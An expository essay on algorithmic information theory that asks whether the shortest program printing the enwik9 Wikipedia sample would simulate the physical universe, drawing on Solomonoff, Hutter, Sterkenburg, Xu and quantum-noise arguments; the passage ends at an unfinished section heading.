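# Whether the shortest program that outputs human text simulates the physical world

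## Shortest programs and universal prediction

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in a piece of data by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this idea independently in the 1960s, Solomonoff while looking for one method that could predict any sequence of symbols from the symbols already seen. The theory can be applied to a sample of human writing such as enwik9, the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia as it stood on 3 March 2006. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* uses this file to rank compression programs. A shortest program that prints the file exactly may exploit regularities of spelling, grammar and subject matter, as ordinary compressors do, or it may compute a whole universe from the laws of physics, find the file inside that universe and print it. The question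 is which of these it does, and whether an ideal predictor of human text would rely on programs of the same kind.

### The length of the shortest program

Here, a program is a string of bits that a computer reads from beginning to end. It describes a text if it makes the computer print exactly that text and halt. Any tables or word lists the program relies on are part of it and count toward its length. The computer, or equivalently the programming language, is called the reference machine. It must be universal, meaning it can run any computation that any other computer can run. For a given reference machine, the Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes x.

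The machine in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) has unlimited memory, and nothing in the definition limits its running time. A program that takes longer than the age of the universe to print Wikipedia is as good as one of the same length that takes a second. A program that computes a universe is worth considering only because memory and running time are unlimited.

A string can look patternless and still have low complexity. For example, a short program can compute the first billion digits of π. Besides the method, it needs only the number of digits at which to stop, and writing down a number n takes about log₂ n bits, or about 30 for a billion. By contrast, most sequences of coin flips can hardly be compressed. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a program that saves more than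 k bits. If someone tossed a fair coin eight billion times, enough to fill a file as long as enwik9, the chance that any program could save more than 20 bits on the result would be below one in a million.

Some data fall between these two, with some regularity and some chance. A sequence of tosses from a coin that lands heads nine times in ten takes about 0.47 bits per toss to describe, compared with one bit for a fair coin, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of tosses. Much of the dispute about human text is over whether it is more like the digits of π or the tosses of the biased coin. If Wikipedia follows by computation from simple laws and a simple starting state, a small program can generate it despite its variety, as with π's digits. If chance events keep affecting what people write, the complexity of the text grows with its length.

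All these lengths depend on the reference machine, but changing the machine shifts them by at most a constant that is the same for every text. This is the invariance theorem, which Grünwald and Vitányi explain with two programming languages, LISP and Java. A translator for Java programs can be written in LISP. Putting it in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x. So K(x) in LISP is at most K(x) in Java plus the length of the translator. A translator in the other direction gives the reverse inequality.

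As a text grows without end, the constant per character approaches zero. For one fixed text the constant can still matter, because a contrived universal machine could have enwik9 built in and print it on a one-bit command. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that a statement like K(a) = b means little on its own. How freely one can choose a machine to suit one's conclusion is a serious question for the physics program, but for now it is enough to keep some ordinary machine fixed throughout.

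### Models, leftovers and arithmetic coding

Useful descriptions tend to be two-part codes, which consist of a model and the bits needed to pick out the actual data given that model. Grünwald and Vitányi's example is a record of observations of the planets and stars. One part of the program contains the law of gravity and the settings needed to apply it, and the other lists the measurement errors, which follow no law. Shortest programs can be thought of this way because K(x) equals, up to a constant, the length of the shortest two-part code for x.

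With text the model usually takes the form of probabilities. If a model M gives the text a probability P(text), the total is

length of M + log₂(1/P(text)).

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter funds the Hutter Prize for better compression of enwik9. The prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* illustrates the trade-off with two useless models. One gives enwik9 a probability of 1, so the second term vanishes, but the model has to contain the whole file. The other treats all files of that length as equally likely, so the model is tiny, but the second term is as long as the file. Any real compression falls between these extremes.

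Arithmetic coding turns predictions into a file of the stated length. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities, keeps the piece for the symbol that actually comes next, and repeats this within that piece. After the last symbol, the remaining interval is P(text) wide, and specifying a number inside it takes about log₂(1/P(text)) bits. For example, three symbols with predicted probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 leave an interval 1/64 wide, which takes about 6 bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) puts the overhead for a whole text at no more than a bit or two, if the arithmetic is exact. A decoder with the same model makes the same divisions and recovers the text.

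The number of bits also measures how well a predictor does. Each symbol adds log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave that symbol before seeing it. The sum over the text is the predictor's log loss, which language model training reduces. Predicting well is therefore the same as compressing well, except that log loss leaves out the length of the model, which Kolmogorov complexity counts in full.

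### A mixture of all programs

A forecaster cannot know in advance which model will best predict a text, so Solomonoff proposed using all of them at once. Suppose the reference machine reads fair coin flips as its program. Any particular program of ℓ bits then occurs with probability 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. The universal prior of a text x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. It equals the sum of 2^−ℓ over all programs whose output begins with x, excluding those that merely extend another program in the sum. The predicted probability that the next symbol is s is M(xs)/M(x), where xs is x followed by s.

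The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg reaches the same construction from another side. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, the most current account of the subject, begins with a list of predictors, each of which gives any text x a probability μᵢ(x). Each predictor gets a starting weight w(i), and the weights sum to at most 1. The mixture is

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + …

As the text comes in, each predictor's weight rises or falls according to the probability it gave to the symbols that appeared, so a predictor that keeps giving them low probabilities soon has almost no weight. With the right list of predictors, the class of these mixtures is identical to the class of coin-flip priors. That list includes programs that at some point stop printing without ever halting, so the probabilities for the next symbol can sum to slightly less than 1.

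The argument for the mixture depends on a bound with a three-line proof. Let i be any predictor on the list and x any text.

1. ξ(x) ≥ w(i)μᵢ(x), because the right-hand side is one term of the sum and no term is negative.
2. −log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i), by taking logarithms and changing signs.
3. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds predictor i's by at most −log₂ w(i).

If a predictor has weight 2^−ℓ in the mixture, the mixture's total excess loss over that predictor is at most ℓ bits, however long the text. Against a predictor that takes 100,000 bits to write down, the mixture loses at most 100,000 bits over all of enwik9, or a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. The proof requires no assumption about where the text came from. Sterkenburg calls this kind of guarantee optimality, and in his earlier thesis, *Universal Prediction* (2018), he distinguishes it from reliability,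 which means predicting nearly as well as someone who knew the true source. The mixture is also reliable if the source is computable. *Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) restates Solomonoff's result that the expected squared errors in the mixture's probabilities, summed over an unlimited future, total less than about 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true probabilities, up to an additive constant.

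Both results are about predictions and don't show how a program produces them. The proof uses only a predictor's weight and the probabilities it gives to texts, so the bound is the same for a physics program and a program built on word statistics if they have the same length and make the same predictions. The mixture can also do almost as well as the best physics program without giving physics programs most of its weight, because a shorter program of another kind may have predicted just as well.

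Sterkenburg raises a related doubt about simplicity. The guarantee comes from line 1, which holds for any positive weights, including weights with no obvious connection to program length. So the mixture's success at prediction is not evidence that short programs are the true ones. That seems right, and it means that an argument for a claim about physics inside the ideal predictor has to compare the lengths of competing programs in bits.

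### What "the shortest program simulates physics" could mean

People who discuss this claim often confuse three questions. The narrowest is about a single finite text: what does the shortest program that prints enwik9 and then halts do? Any part of the program whose length doesn't grow with the amount of text, such as the statement of a physical law, counts in full toward the total length. The program only has to reproduce enwik9, so it could be the shortest and still be very bad at predicting the next Wikipedia article.

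Prediction depends on which programs have most of the weight after the mixture is conditioned on enwik9. The total weight of a kind of program depends on how many such programs there are, as well as on their lengths. A million programs that are each ten bits longer than the shortest one together have about a thousand times its weight. If one kind of program can be written in many more ways than another, it can therefore have most of the weight even when the shortest program is of the other kind.

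One can also ask which program is best as the amount of text grows without limit. The fixed length of each program and the choice of reference machine then stop mattering, and the best program is the one that needs the fewest bits for each further character. This version of the question most favors a program with a long physical model, because any steady saving per character, however slight, eventually exceeds the length of the model. But humans have written a finite amount, so an answer that holds in the limit may be false for every collection of text that will ever exist.

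The first two answers differ very little in code length. Hutter compares the mixture's code length, −log₂ M(x), with the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. The shortest program is at least as long as the mixture's code length, and exceeds it by at most twice the logarithm of the program's own length, plus a constant. For typical samples from a computable source, the gap stays below a fixed number of bits as the text grows, but the mathematician Péter Gács showed in 1983 that it can be arbitrarily large for some strings. The best existing compressor reduces enwik9 to about 860 million bits, so the gap for this file is at most about 60 bits plus the constant.

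Sixty bits is negligible compared with the length of the file, but as a ratio of weights it is 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion. The theorem therefore allows the shortest program to be a physics program while programs of another sort have practically all the weight, or the other way round. It does not settle whether this happens with human text.

The shortest program and the mixture of all programs can give similar code lengths but very different predictions. Hutter builds a universal machine on which one 64-bit program prints zeros forever, while each of about 18 billion billion other 64-bit programs prints a different number of zeros and then switches to ones. Suppose the machine has printed a thousand zeros. The shortest program that prints a zero next and the shortest that prints a one next are equally long, so a forecaster who uses only the shortest program can't choose between them.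 The mixture includes every program consistent with the output so far. Nearly all of these print another zero next, so the mixture gives a one a probability of about one in 18 billion billion.

Paul Vitányi and Ming Li argued in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* that choosing the continuation that adds least to the length of the shortest program is, in the long run, as good as choosing the most probable one. Hutter rejects this corollary. He proves that predictions from the shortest program converge to the correct ones when a deterministic program generates the sequence, but can fail to converge when the source involves chance. He does not expect such failures on sequences met in practice. Still, showing that the shortest program for a text does something is not enough to show that an ideal predictor of text does it too.

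### Why nobody can look up the answer

No program computes Kolmogorov complexity. If one did, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least m. The second program would need a fixed number of bits for the method and roughly 2 log₂ m bits for the number m. For large enough m, that total is less than m, so the program would be shorter than the shortest program that prints the string, which is a contradiction.

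One can in principle approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length never increases and eventually reaches K(x), but nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x.

Lower bounds on complexity are harder to prove than upper bounds. Grünwald and Vitányi show, by an argument much like the one about m, that a system of mathematical axioms that takes f bits to state cannot prove that any particular string has complexity far above f. They suggest 10,000 bits as a generous size for any set of axioms that people would find interesting. So it is probably impossible to prove that no program of a few kilobytes outputs enwik9. The physics program cannot be refuted that way, but this is only weak support for it, because the same is true of every other very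 short program that anyone might propose.

The universal mixture cannot be computed either. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate an endless sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The predictor then loses at least one bit on every symbol of a computable sequence, so no runnable predictor can have the mixture's guarantee. Sterkenburg, who traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, concludes that there is no universal prediction method and that every usable method relies on restrictive assumptions about its data.

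That conclusion is a bigger problem for using the mixture as a guide to building learning machines than for the question about Wikipedia, because enwik9 has a shortest program on any given machine whether or not anyone can identify it. But it means every length in this debate is either an upper bound or an estimate. The upper bounds for ordinary compression are reliable because somebody has written the program and measured the output. Nobody has written the physics program, so its length is estimated by adding up guesses about its parts.

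## The argument that the shortest program computes the universe

The argument for the physics program starts from the fact that people write in a physical world. If the history of that world follows from a short description, so does everything anyone has written in it, including a text such as enwik9.

1. The universe is computable: with enough time and memory, some program outputs its whole history.
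2. The laws of physics and the starting state of the universe take few bits to state.
3. The text is somewhere in that history.
4. Finding the text there and printing it takes few further bits.
5. So a program of a few kilobytes outputs the text.

Step 5 gives only an upper bound on the text's Kolmogorov complexity. To conclude that the shortest program computes the universe, one must also assume that no other kind of program is shorter. For enwik9, this assumption seems modest at first, since the best existing compression takes about 860 million bits, while a program of a few kilobytes takes only tens of thousands.

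### A few kilobytes for Wikipedia

Hutter gives the argument in the Human Knowledge Compression Contest FAQ, as a thought experiment about how far enwik9 could be compressed. He allows about 100 bits to locate the file in the simulated universe and on the order of 10,000 bits to interpret and print it, and concludes that the whole program might take only a few kilobytes. He adds that if quantum events are truly random, their effect on enwik9 would set a lower limit on its compressed size.

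His argument requires the universe to be computable from simple initial conditions, and he compares it to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A starting pattern of ten live cells can grow forever under these rules, and larger patterns can act as universal computers. A short description can therefore produce a very complicated history, but this doesn't show that our universe's history has a short description.

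The FAQ has no figure for the laws themselves. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, makes a rough estimate for the standard model of particle physics, which covers every known force except gravity, together with a theory of gravity. The equations and their 20 or so measured constants fill about a page. Defining the symbols and operators takes a second page, and the underlying mathematics of numbers and sets a third. Turning these three pages of logic into a working program in the language C brings the total to around ten pages, or 20,000 bytes. That would be a naive way to write it, and Hutter conjectures that the shortest program might be a tenth as long, which is 2,000 bytes or 16,000 bits. Combined with the FAQ's figures, this gives

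16,000 + 100 + 10,000 = 26,100 bits,

or about 3.3 kilobytes, some 33,000 times shorter than the best existing compression of enwik9. With the naive program for the laws the total is about 21 kilobytes, still 5,000 times shorter.

Hutter calls these numbers rule-of-thumb guesses. He says the equations are probably inconsistent as they stand, and that it isn't clear how to turn them into a program that simulates anything. He also assumes, only for the sake of discussion, that the two theories together form a complete one. Physicists have no accepted theory that unifies them, and the simulation would need one because it would have to start at the big bang. String theory is a candidate, but Hutter expects it to be about the same length, because its greater elegance is offset by the need to specify how its extra dimensions are curled up.

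*Seeking Inspiration from the Standard Model in Order to Go Beyond it* (1994), another attempt to count the bits in the standard model, suggests that the background could take more bits than the theory itself. It says that teaching someone general physics and the concepts behind the theory would take a huge amount of information, but leaves this out of the count because it has no bearing on how good the theory is. A program would have to include its background, but only the mathematics, which is much shorter than a physics course. Two of Hutter's first three pages are for this mathematics.

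*Uncomputability and physical law* (2013) points out that the most concise statement of a set of physical laws is in general uncomputable, so nobody can calculate how many bits the laws need. For enwik9, their length hardly matters. Even if they took a thousand times as many bits as Hutter conjectures, they would fill two megabytes, and the physics program would still be more than fifty times shorter than the best existing compression. A more serious gap is the starting state of the universe. Hutter's definition of a theory's length includes it, but he sets aside none of his ten pages for it. The sum of 26,100 bits therefore assumes that the starting state needs almost no bits.

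### Why the location counts

A simple program can output a string that contains every finite string of bits. Hutter's example writes the binary numbers one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) to make an endless string that begins 11011100101. This string contains enwik9 and, if such a record is finite, a complete digital record of the observable universe. The program is far shorter than any program for the laws of physics. Hutter calls the result an "All-a-Carte" theory and regards it as a theory of nothing, because nobody can use it to predict anything without knowing where in the string to look.

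His remedy is to count the observer's location as part of the theory. Among theories that fit the observations, one should choose the theory with the smallest value of

length of starting state + length of laws + length of location.

This rules out the all-strings program. Read as a binary number, enwik9 has about eight billion bits, and it appears in the string when the count reaches that number. Specifying that point requires writing down the number, which is the file itself. The file might also occur earlier by chance, across the boundary between two other numbers. But a given pattern of n bits should first appear after roughly 2ⁿ places, and a position that large takes about n bits to write, so giving the position saves nothing on average.

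Hutter needs a separate rule for counting the observer's location because he is comparing theories of the universe, which don't print any particular observer's data. For enwik9, the definition of Kolmogorov complexity already requires counting the location. A program that prints every string doesn't print only enwik9 and then halt, and the instructions that would make it do so include enwik9's location in the output.

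The same length count applies to a program that runs every computable universe. To predict anything with it, we have to specify which universe is ours, which amounts to supplying the program for our universe. Hutter shows that the total length is then that of an ordinary physical theory plus a small constant for the code that runs all the other universes.

A model of a bigger universe can be shorter overall, even counting the bits needed to locate the observer in it. Hutter compares the Earth-centered and Sun-centered models of the solar system on the astronomical tables available in 1600. The Earth-centered model gives the planets' positions roughly as astronomers saw them. The Sun-centered model has simpler motions but needs an extra calculation to turn them into a view from the Earth. If both fitted the tables equally well, the Sun-centered model would be better only if it saved more bits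 on the motions than the extra calculation required. The physics program makes the same tradeoff in an extreme form. Its core is very simple, but the core's output is very different from a page of Wikipedia, so the program needs more bits, for the index and the bridge rule, to extract the page.

### How a universe can be shorter to describe than a part of it

Computing billions of galaxies to obtain one file would take enormous amounts of time and memory, but Kolmogorov complexity counts only the bits needed to specify the computation, and a large object can take fewer bits to specify than one of its parts.

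Jürgen Schmidhuber argues in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997) that computing all universes takes less information than computing just one. A short program can run every program in turn. It gives the first program every second step, the second program every second one of the remaining steps, and so on, so that it eventually reaches every moment of every computable universe. A program that computes only one arbitrarily chosen history will almost always be about as long as the history itself, because almost all histories are incompressible. The physicist Max Tegmark had made a similar argument in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* (1996). *The Beginning and the End* (2013), which criticizes Tegmark's reasoning, reports an example in which a large, arbitrarily chosen whole number takes many bits to specify, while a few lines of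 code can list all whole numbers.

Schmidhuber and Tegmark compare a whole collection with one of its members, while the argument for the physics program compares one universe with something inside it, but the same reasoning applies. For example, a thousand digits of π, starting at a position that itself has a hundred digits, take about 3,300 bits to write out directly. Giving the starting position and a method for computing π takes about 330 bits plus the length of the method. Describing all of π takes only the method. The passage therefore takes more bits to describe than the whole of π, and the best way to specify it is probably to generate π and say where to look.

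Describing a part never takes more bits than describing the whole and the part's location in it, up to a constant. This bound is useful only when the location takes few bits to specify, and it doesn't rule out a shorter description of the part. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* (2001) raises a related objection to Tegmark, whose universe includes every outcome that quantum mechanics allows. It argues that physics may deal with the information observers find in just one of the resulting histories, however simple the total may be. This objection seems right for a program that has to print one particular encyclopedia, because the encyclopedia exists in only some of the histories and picking out a suitable one takes bits too.

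Mark Xu applies the comparison of whole and part to human writing in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay mainly about what might happen if simulated agents tried to influence the universal prior. Xu asks which program is the simplest that predicts what a certain person will type next, and lists four candidates:

1. simulate the person and the immediate surroundings;
2. simulate the whole Earth;
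3. simulate the universe from its beginning;
4. simulate a different universe that has reason to simulate ours.

The first program has to contain a description of the person. A human brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, so storing one bit for each would make the program more than 100,000 times longer than the best compression of enwik9. The second program needs a description of the Earth on some date. The third needs only the starting state of the universe, which Xu expects to be simpler. The third program runs for far longer, but a larger number of steps doesn't necessarily take more bits to write. For example, 10^100 can be written in a few characters, while an arbitrary 50-digit number takes about 166 bits.

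The typing is easier to find in the local simulation because that simulation is built around the person at the keyboard. Xu thinks simulating the universe may still be the shortest option overall, but warns that the instructions for picking out the typing are probably very complicated. The fourth program could be even shorter if the other universe had simpler laws than ours.

The case for the larger simulation is stronger for Wikipedia than for text by one typist. Many thousands of people contributed to Wikipedia, and a program of the first type would need a separate description of each. A simulation that starts before any of them were born needs only one starting state for all of them.

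However, Xu's candidates are all simulations, so ranking them can't show that the shortest predictor is a simulation. The local simulation also seems to need so many bits partly because it records the brain in physical detail. A program could leave out the synapses and represent only what a person knows and how that person tends to write. Such an intermediate program could be many thousands of times shorter than a synapse-by-synapse simulation. To be shorter than the universe simulation as well, it would have to state its facts about people in fewer bits than a physics program needs to derive them.

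### The informal claim about language models

A looser version of the argument is common in discussions of language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave a well-known statement of it in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had suggested that a system trained to predict human text might match people but never surpass them. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He conceded that such prediction is statistics, but said that compressing the statistics requires understanding what about the world produces them.

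Sutskever's claim differs from Hutter's in what the program represents. Sutskever describes the underlying reality in terms of people who have thoughts, feelings and ideas and who do things in certain ways. A program could represent all of that without representing any particles. If he is right, programs with some model of the world outperform programs that model only the text, but this leaves open whether the world model includes physics. The two claims also differ in the computing resources they allow. A trained network has to produce each prediction quickly and with limited memory, so it could not learn to compute the universe from the big bang onward.

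The argument has force because facts about the world make text easier to predict, and a long enough text contains many statements that follow from the same fact. A predictor can save bits by representing that fact once, but only if the saving exceeds the bits needed to state the fact and connect it to the words. The claim therefore depends heavily on what "well enough" means. For any finite text, some causes leave too little trace to be worth representing, and the informal claim offers no way to tell in advance whether the laws of physics are among them.

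### Which premises could fail

The claim that the universe is computable is empirical, and nobody has established it. Hutter lists it among his assumptions. Schmidhuber assumes more specifically that time advances in discrete steps and that a finite number of bits describes the state of the universe at each step. Established theories use continuous space and time. Hutter replies that one could list all the points with rational coordinates and record whether a particle occupies each one, which would turn even a continuous universe into a string of bits. But that string would be infinite, and an infinite string need not have a program that computes it.

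If the premise fails, no program outputs the exact history of the universe. A weaker physics program might still work as a two-part code that combines physical laws with a table correcting their errors. When a theory gives only probabilities, as quantum mechanics does on the usual reading, the table records how chance events turned out. Such a program could still be the best available, but its length would depend on how many corrections the text required, so there would be no reason to expect it to fit in a few kilobytes.

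The second premise has two halves, and the evidence that the laws of physics are short is much stronger than the evidence for the other half. As Schmidhuber notes, all electrons appear to behave alike. A few equations with about 20 constants also account for an enormous range of experiments. Physicists still don't know what dark matter is, but another particle or force of the familiar kind would add little to the length of the laws.

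The length of the starting state is harder to judge. Measurements of the oldest light in the sky show that the early universe was almost uniform, with differences of about one part in 100,000 from place to place. Galaxies later grew out of those differences. If a simple process with no randomness produced them, they add almost nothing to the program's length. If they follow no rule, the program has to include whatever detail about them affected the text. For enwik9, the physics program is shorter than the best existing compression as long as its starting state takes up less than about 860 million bits.

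The constants raise a similar difficulty. Hutter cites a general result that a model fitted to n observations needs about ½ log₂ n bits for each constant, or about 16 bits each for the eight billion bits of enwik9. But the result applies to smooth models, in which a slightly wrong constant leads to slightly wrong predictions. A planet's history is not smooth in this sense, because a tiny change in the strength of a force would eventually change the weather, and then who met whom and who was born. So unless some formula fixes the constants exactly, the program has to include enough extra digits to produce the right history, and those digits serve the same purpose as a record of chance events.

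The actual universe contains the text, since copies of enwik9 are stored on many disks. The third premise also requires the computed history to be ours. A program with the right laws but a different outcome for some early event would compute a universe without Wikipedia, and very likely without human beings. The first two premises therefore have to show that the program computes our exact history, rather than a typical history under the same laws. This is probably the argument's weakest point, because evidence that the laws are short doesn't show that they lead to only one history.

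The fourth premise is mostly a matter of programming. Hutter's figure of 10,000 bits for interpreting and printing the file is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and Xu's warning suggests it could be much too low. As with the laws, a large error would matter little for enwik9, because a bridge rule a thousand times longer would take ten million bits, or a little over a megabyte.

Suppose that all four premises are true. It still has to be shown that the shortest program, and not just a short one, computes a universe. A text-level program could be the shortest only if it also fit into about three kilobytes. The software in current compressors is typically under 100 kilobytes, according to the Human Knowledge Compression Contest FAQ, but it comes with an archive of more than 100 million bytes that holds what the software failed to predict, including names, dates and populations that no rule of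 language determines. It is hard to see how a program could reduce all of this to three kilobytes without computing the events that the articles describe. So in a universe without chance and with a simple beginning, the shortest program for enwik9 very probably computes a universe, though it may not be ours if a universe with simpler laws also contains the file.

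## What chance events add to the program

The estimate of 26,100 bits for the physics program covers the laws, the location of the text and the code that prints it. It includes no bits for chance events, so it is complete only if the laws and the starting state determine every later event. Under the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, they don't. The theory gives a probability that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, and nothing else about the atom determines whether it will. If such events affected what people wrote, the laws and the starting state allow a vast range of possible encyclopedias, and the program needs more bits to specify enwik9.

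### The length of a probabilistic theory

Hutter extends the length count to theories of this kind. Let Q(u) be the probability that a theory gives to a complete history u of the universe, and S(o|u) the probability that an observer in that history records the observations o. The theory then gives the observations the probability

P(o) = sum over all u of S(o|u) × Q(u),

and the total length to minimize is

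length of Q + length of S + log₂(1/P(o)).

For the physics program, Q is the laws and the starting state, S is the index and the bridge rule, o is the text, and the last term is the number of noise bits. In a deterministic universe that contains the text, P(o) is 1, so there are no noise bits and the total is the same sum that gave the few-kilobyte figure.

Hutter's example is the beginning of π in binary. For the first 28 digits, 1100100100001111110110101010, a model of fair coin tosses is tiny but needs 28 noise bits, one for each digit. A program for π needs no noise bits but is longer than the coin model, so it is shorter than the coin model and its noise bits combined only when the string is long enough. Present theories of physics also need noise bits, and Hutter says that quantum randomness adds "huge additive constants" to otherwise elegant theories. The observations he considers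 include everything an observer has ever experienced, though, and a text records far less than that.

If a text is a sample from P, then log₂(1/P) is very probably close to the length of its shortest program, because the texts whose shortest program is more than k bits shorter than this have a total probability below 2⁻ᵏ. So if the laws are right, the noise bits for enwik9 are very unlikely to exceed the 860 million bits of its best existing compression by more than the few bits needed to specify where to find the text.

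The same reasoning applies to every other kind of program. A program that models only the text is very unlikely to be much shorter than the noise bits, however well it handles grammar, because the text contains the chance outcomes that shaped it, whichever program prints it.

### Why most chance events cost nothing

Even 860 million bits is tiny compared with what it would take to record the world's chance events. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2012) uses figures for air that imply about a billion collisions per second for each molecule. A program that stored one bit per collision in a liter of air would need about 10³¹ bits for each second of history.

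The physics program doesn't have to store the outcome of a chance event unless it affects the text. Suppose a universe consists of three fair coin tosses and its only text is one word, which is "tea" if the first coin lands heads and "coffee" if it lands tails. The other two coins affect something that nobody writes down. In the actual history, the word is "tea".

1. A program that reproduces the exact history has to store all three results, which takes 3 bits.
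2. A different program runs all eight possible histories and gives each a probability of 1/8.
3. It adds up the four histories in which the word is "tea", so P(tea) = 4/8 = 1/2. The other four give P(coffee) = 1/2.
4. It decodes the word from these two probabilities by arithmetic coding, which takes log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

If there were a thousand irrelevant coins instead of two, the second program would have to run 2¹⁰⁰¹ histories but would still need only one noise bit. Running time doesn't count toward the program's length, and the code for the summing is probably short.

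An event can also affect the text only slightly. If the word were "coffee" only when all three coins landed tails, and "tea" otherwise, "tea" would have a probability of 7/8 and take 0.19 bits to encode, while "coffee" would take 3 bits.

The universal prior does the same addition without any special code. In the first version of the toy universe, four programs print "tea", and each stores three one-bit results. The stored bits reduce each program's weight to an eighth of what it would be without them, so the four together have half the weight of one program with no stored bits.

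An event can have large consequences and still add almost nothing to the program's length. Fertilization selects one sperm out of something like a hundred million, which takes about 27 bits to record. Recording this for the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived would take nearly 3 trillion bits, more than 300 times the size of uncompressed enwik9. If a different sperm had fertilized an egg in some medieval village, everything that came later might have been different in detail. But the probability that someone would eventually write enwik9 would have been about as small as before, so that one outcome adds almost nothing to the program. The program needs bits for past events only to the extent that the text contains information about them.

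### Chance before the writing and chance during it

Some of the remaining noise bits record what happened before anyone wrote the text, such as which species evolved, which languages developed and who was born. Others record chance events during the writing, such as whether an editor typed "large" or "big".

The program has to specify most of the earlier history only once. After it has specified the chance events that led to English, it can use the language in every article. Even a very unlikely history adds few bits. If the chance of a world with English-speaking humans and an online encyclopedia were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, picking out such a world would take about 3,300 bits, or some 400 bytes.

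A longer text reveals more of the past, so the program needs more bits to describe it. An article about a town adds its name, founding date and population, and chance probably had a part in all three. But later articles often mention the same wars, places and people, so the number of bits needed for the past grows more and more slowly. If the past before the first word contains a finite amount of information, that number also has an upper limit. Events that occur while people are still writing, such as elections, keep adding bits, though the program can encode each event once for the many pages that mention it.

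Chance in the choice of words keeps adding to the program as the text grows. If the past leaves an average of h bits of chance in each character, then n characters add about h × n bits, which in a long enough text exceeds any part of the program whose length is fixed. In the long run, h can't be higher than the number of bits per character that the best text predictors achieve, but it could be much lower.

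### How far quantum events affect people

The size of h depends on whether quantum events make a difference in writers' brains. Albrecht and Phillips estimate how quickly quantum uncertainty spreads to larger objects. They model several systems as a gas of colliding balls. The uncertainty principle prevents a ball from having an exact position and an exact momentum at the same time, so where it hits the next ball is uncertain by at least some small distance Δb. Each collision multiplies this distance by 1 + 2l/r, where r is the radius of a ball and l is how far it travels between collisions. Once the uncertainty is as large as r, which ball gets hit next is no longer determined.

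For a game of billiards, Δb starts at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ meters, far less than the width of an atomic nucleus. But each collision multiplies it by about 70, so eight collisions are enough. Bumper cars need about 25. Air, and water at body temperature, need less than one, which Albrecht and Phillips take to mean that all randomness in these fluids is quantum in origin.

Albrecht and Phillips then extend the argument to the nervous system. The timing of nerve signals varies by about a millisecond. Earlier work attributes this to ion channels, pores in a nerve cell's membrane that open and close partly at random as the surrounding water jostles them. If the water's motion is quantum noise, so is the variation in timing. Albrecht and Phillips calculate that a millisecond of uncertainty in tossing and catching a coin changes its rotation by about half a turn, enough to make the result of the toss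 a quantum event.

The coin example uses numbers that favor its conclusion. The coin leaves the hand at 10 meters per second, fast enough to rise about 5 meters, and spins more than 600 times a second. At a more ordinary 40 turns a second, the same uncertainty in timing would change the rotation by only about 0.03 of a turn. Albrecht and Phillips call their calculation a plausibility argument and say they have no doubt neglected significant factors. The result for air and water seems more secure than the inference from nerve cells to coins.

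The case for quantum influence on history is stronger, because it needs only a few events with lasting effects. *Some Implications of the Independence Postulate for Physics* (2023) gives the example of radiation that causes mutations in cells. A single mutation can spread through a species. Tegmark argues in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* that gravity amplified quantum fluctuations in the early universe until they affected where planets formed. At least some of these events very likely affected which people exist and what they had to write about.

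It is much less clear how often a quantum event changes a word. A millisecond's delay in one nerve cell may make no difference to a sentence, and noise from many cells may average out. Someone who knows the capital of France will give the same answer however their ion channels behave. But when a writer could as easily begin with either of two words, a very small disturbance may determine which one they use. None of these estimates gives a number of bits per word, so h could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly the whole rate measured for text.

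### Many worlds and the choice of a branch

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the universe. All the branches together evolve without chance, so it might seem that the program no longer needs the noise bits.

In an example from Tegmark, an experimenter prepares n silver atoms and measures a spin for each, with up and down equally likely. If measurements have only one outcome, each adds one bit to the description of the universe. If all outcomes happen, the description stays short, but the universe contains 2ⁿ experimenters with different lists of results. A program that has to print one particular list still needs n bits to specify which experimenter wrote it, the same number as if measurements had only one outcome.

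This holds for unequal probabilities too. Quantum mechanics gives each branch a weight equal to the probability of that outcome under the ordinary interpretation. The branches with enwik9 at the right place therefore have the same total weight as before, P(text), and picking them out takes log₂(1/P(text)) bits. A program can't save these bits by searching the branches for enwik9, because it would have to contain enwik9 to check for a match.

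The same thing can happen without quantum mechanics. *Many Worlds in Context* (2009) describes a hospital that clones a guest and puts the copies in numbered rooms. The procedure can be deterministic and simple to describe, yet each copy finds a room number that nobody could have told it in advance. With a million rooms, a program that prints what one particular copy sees needs about 20 bits to specify the room number.

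### Randomness from a short program

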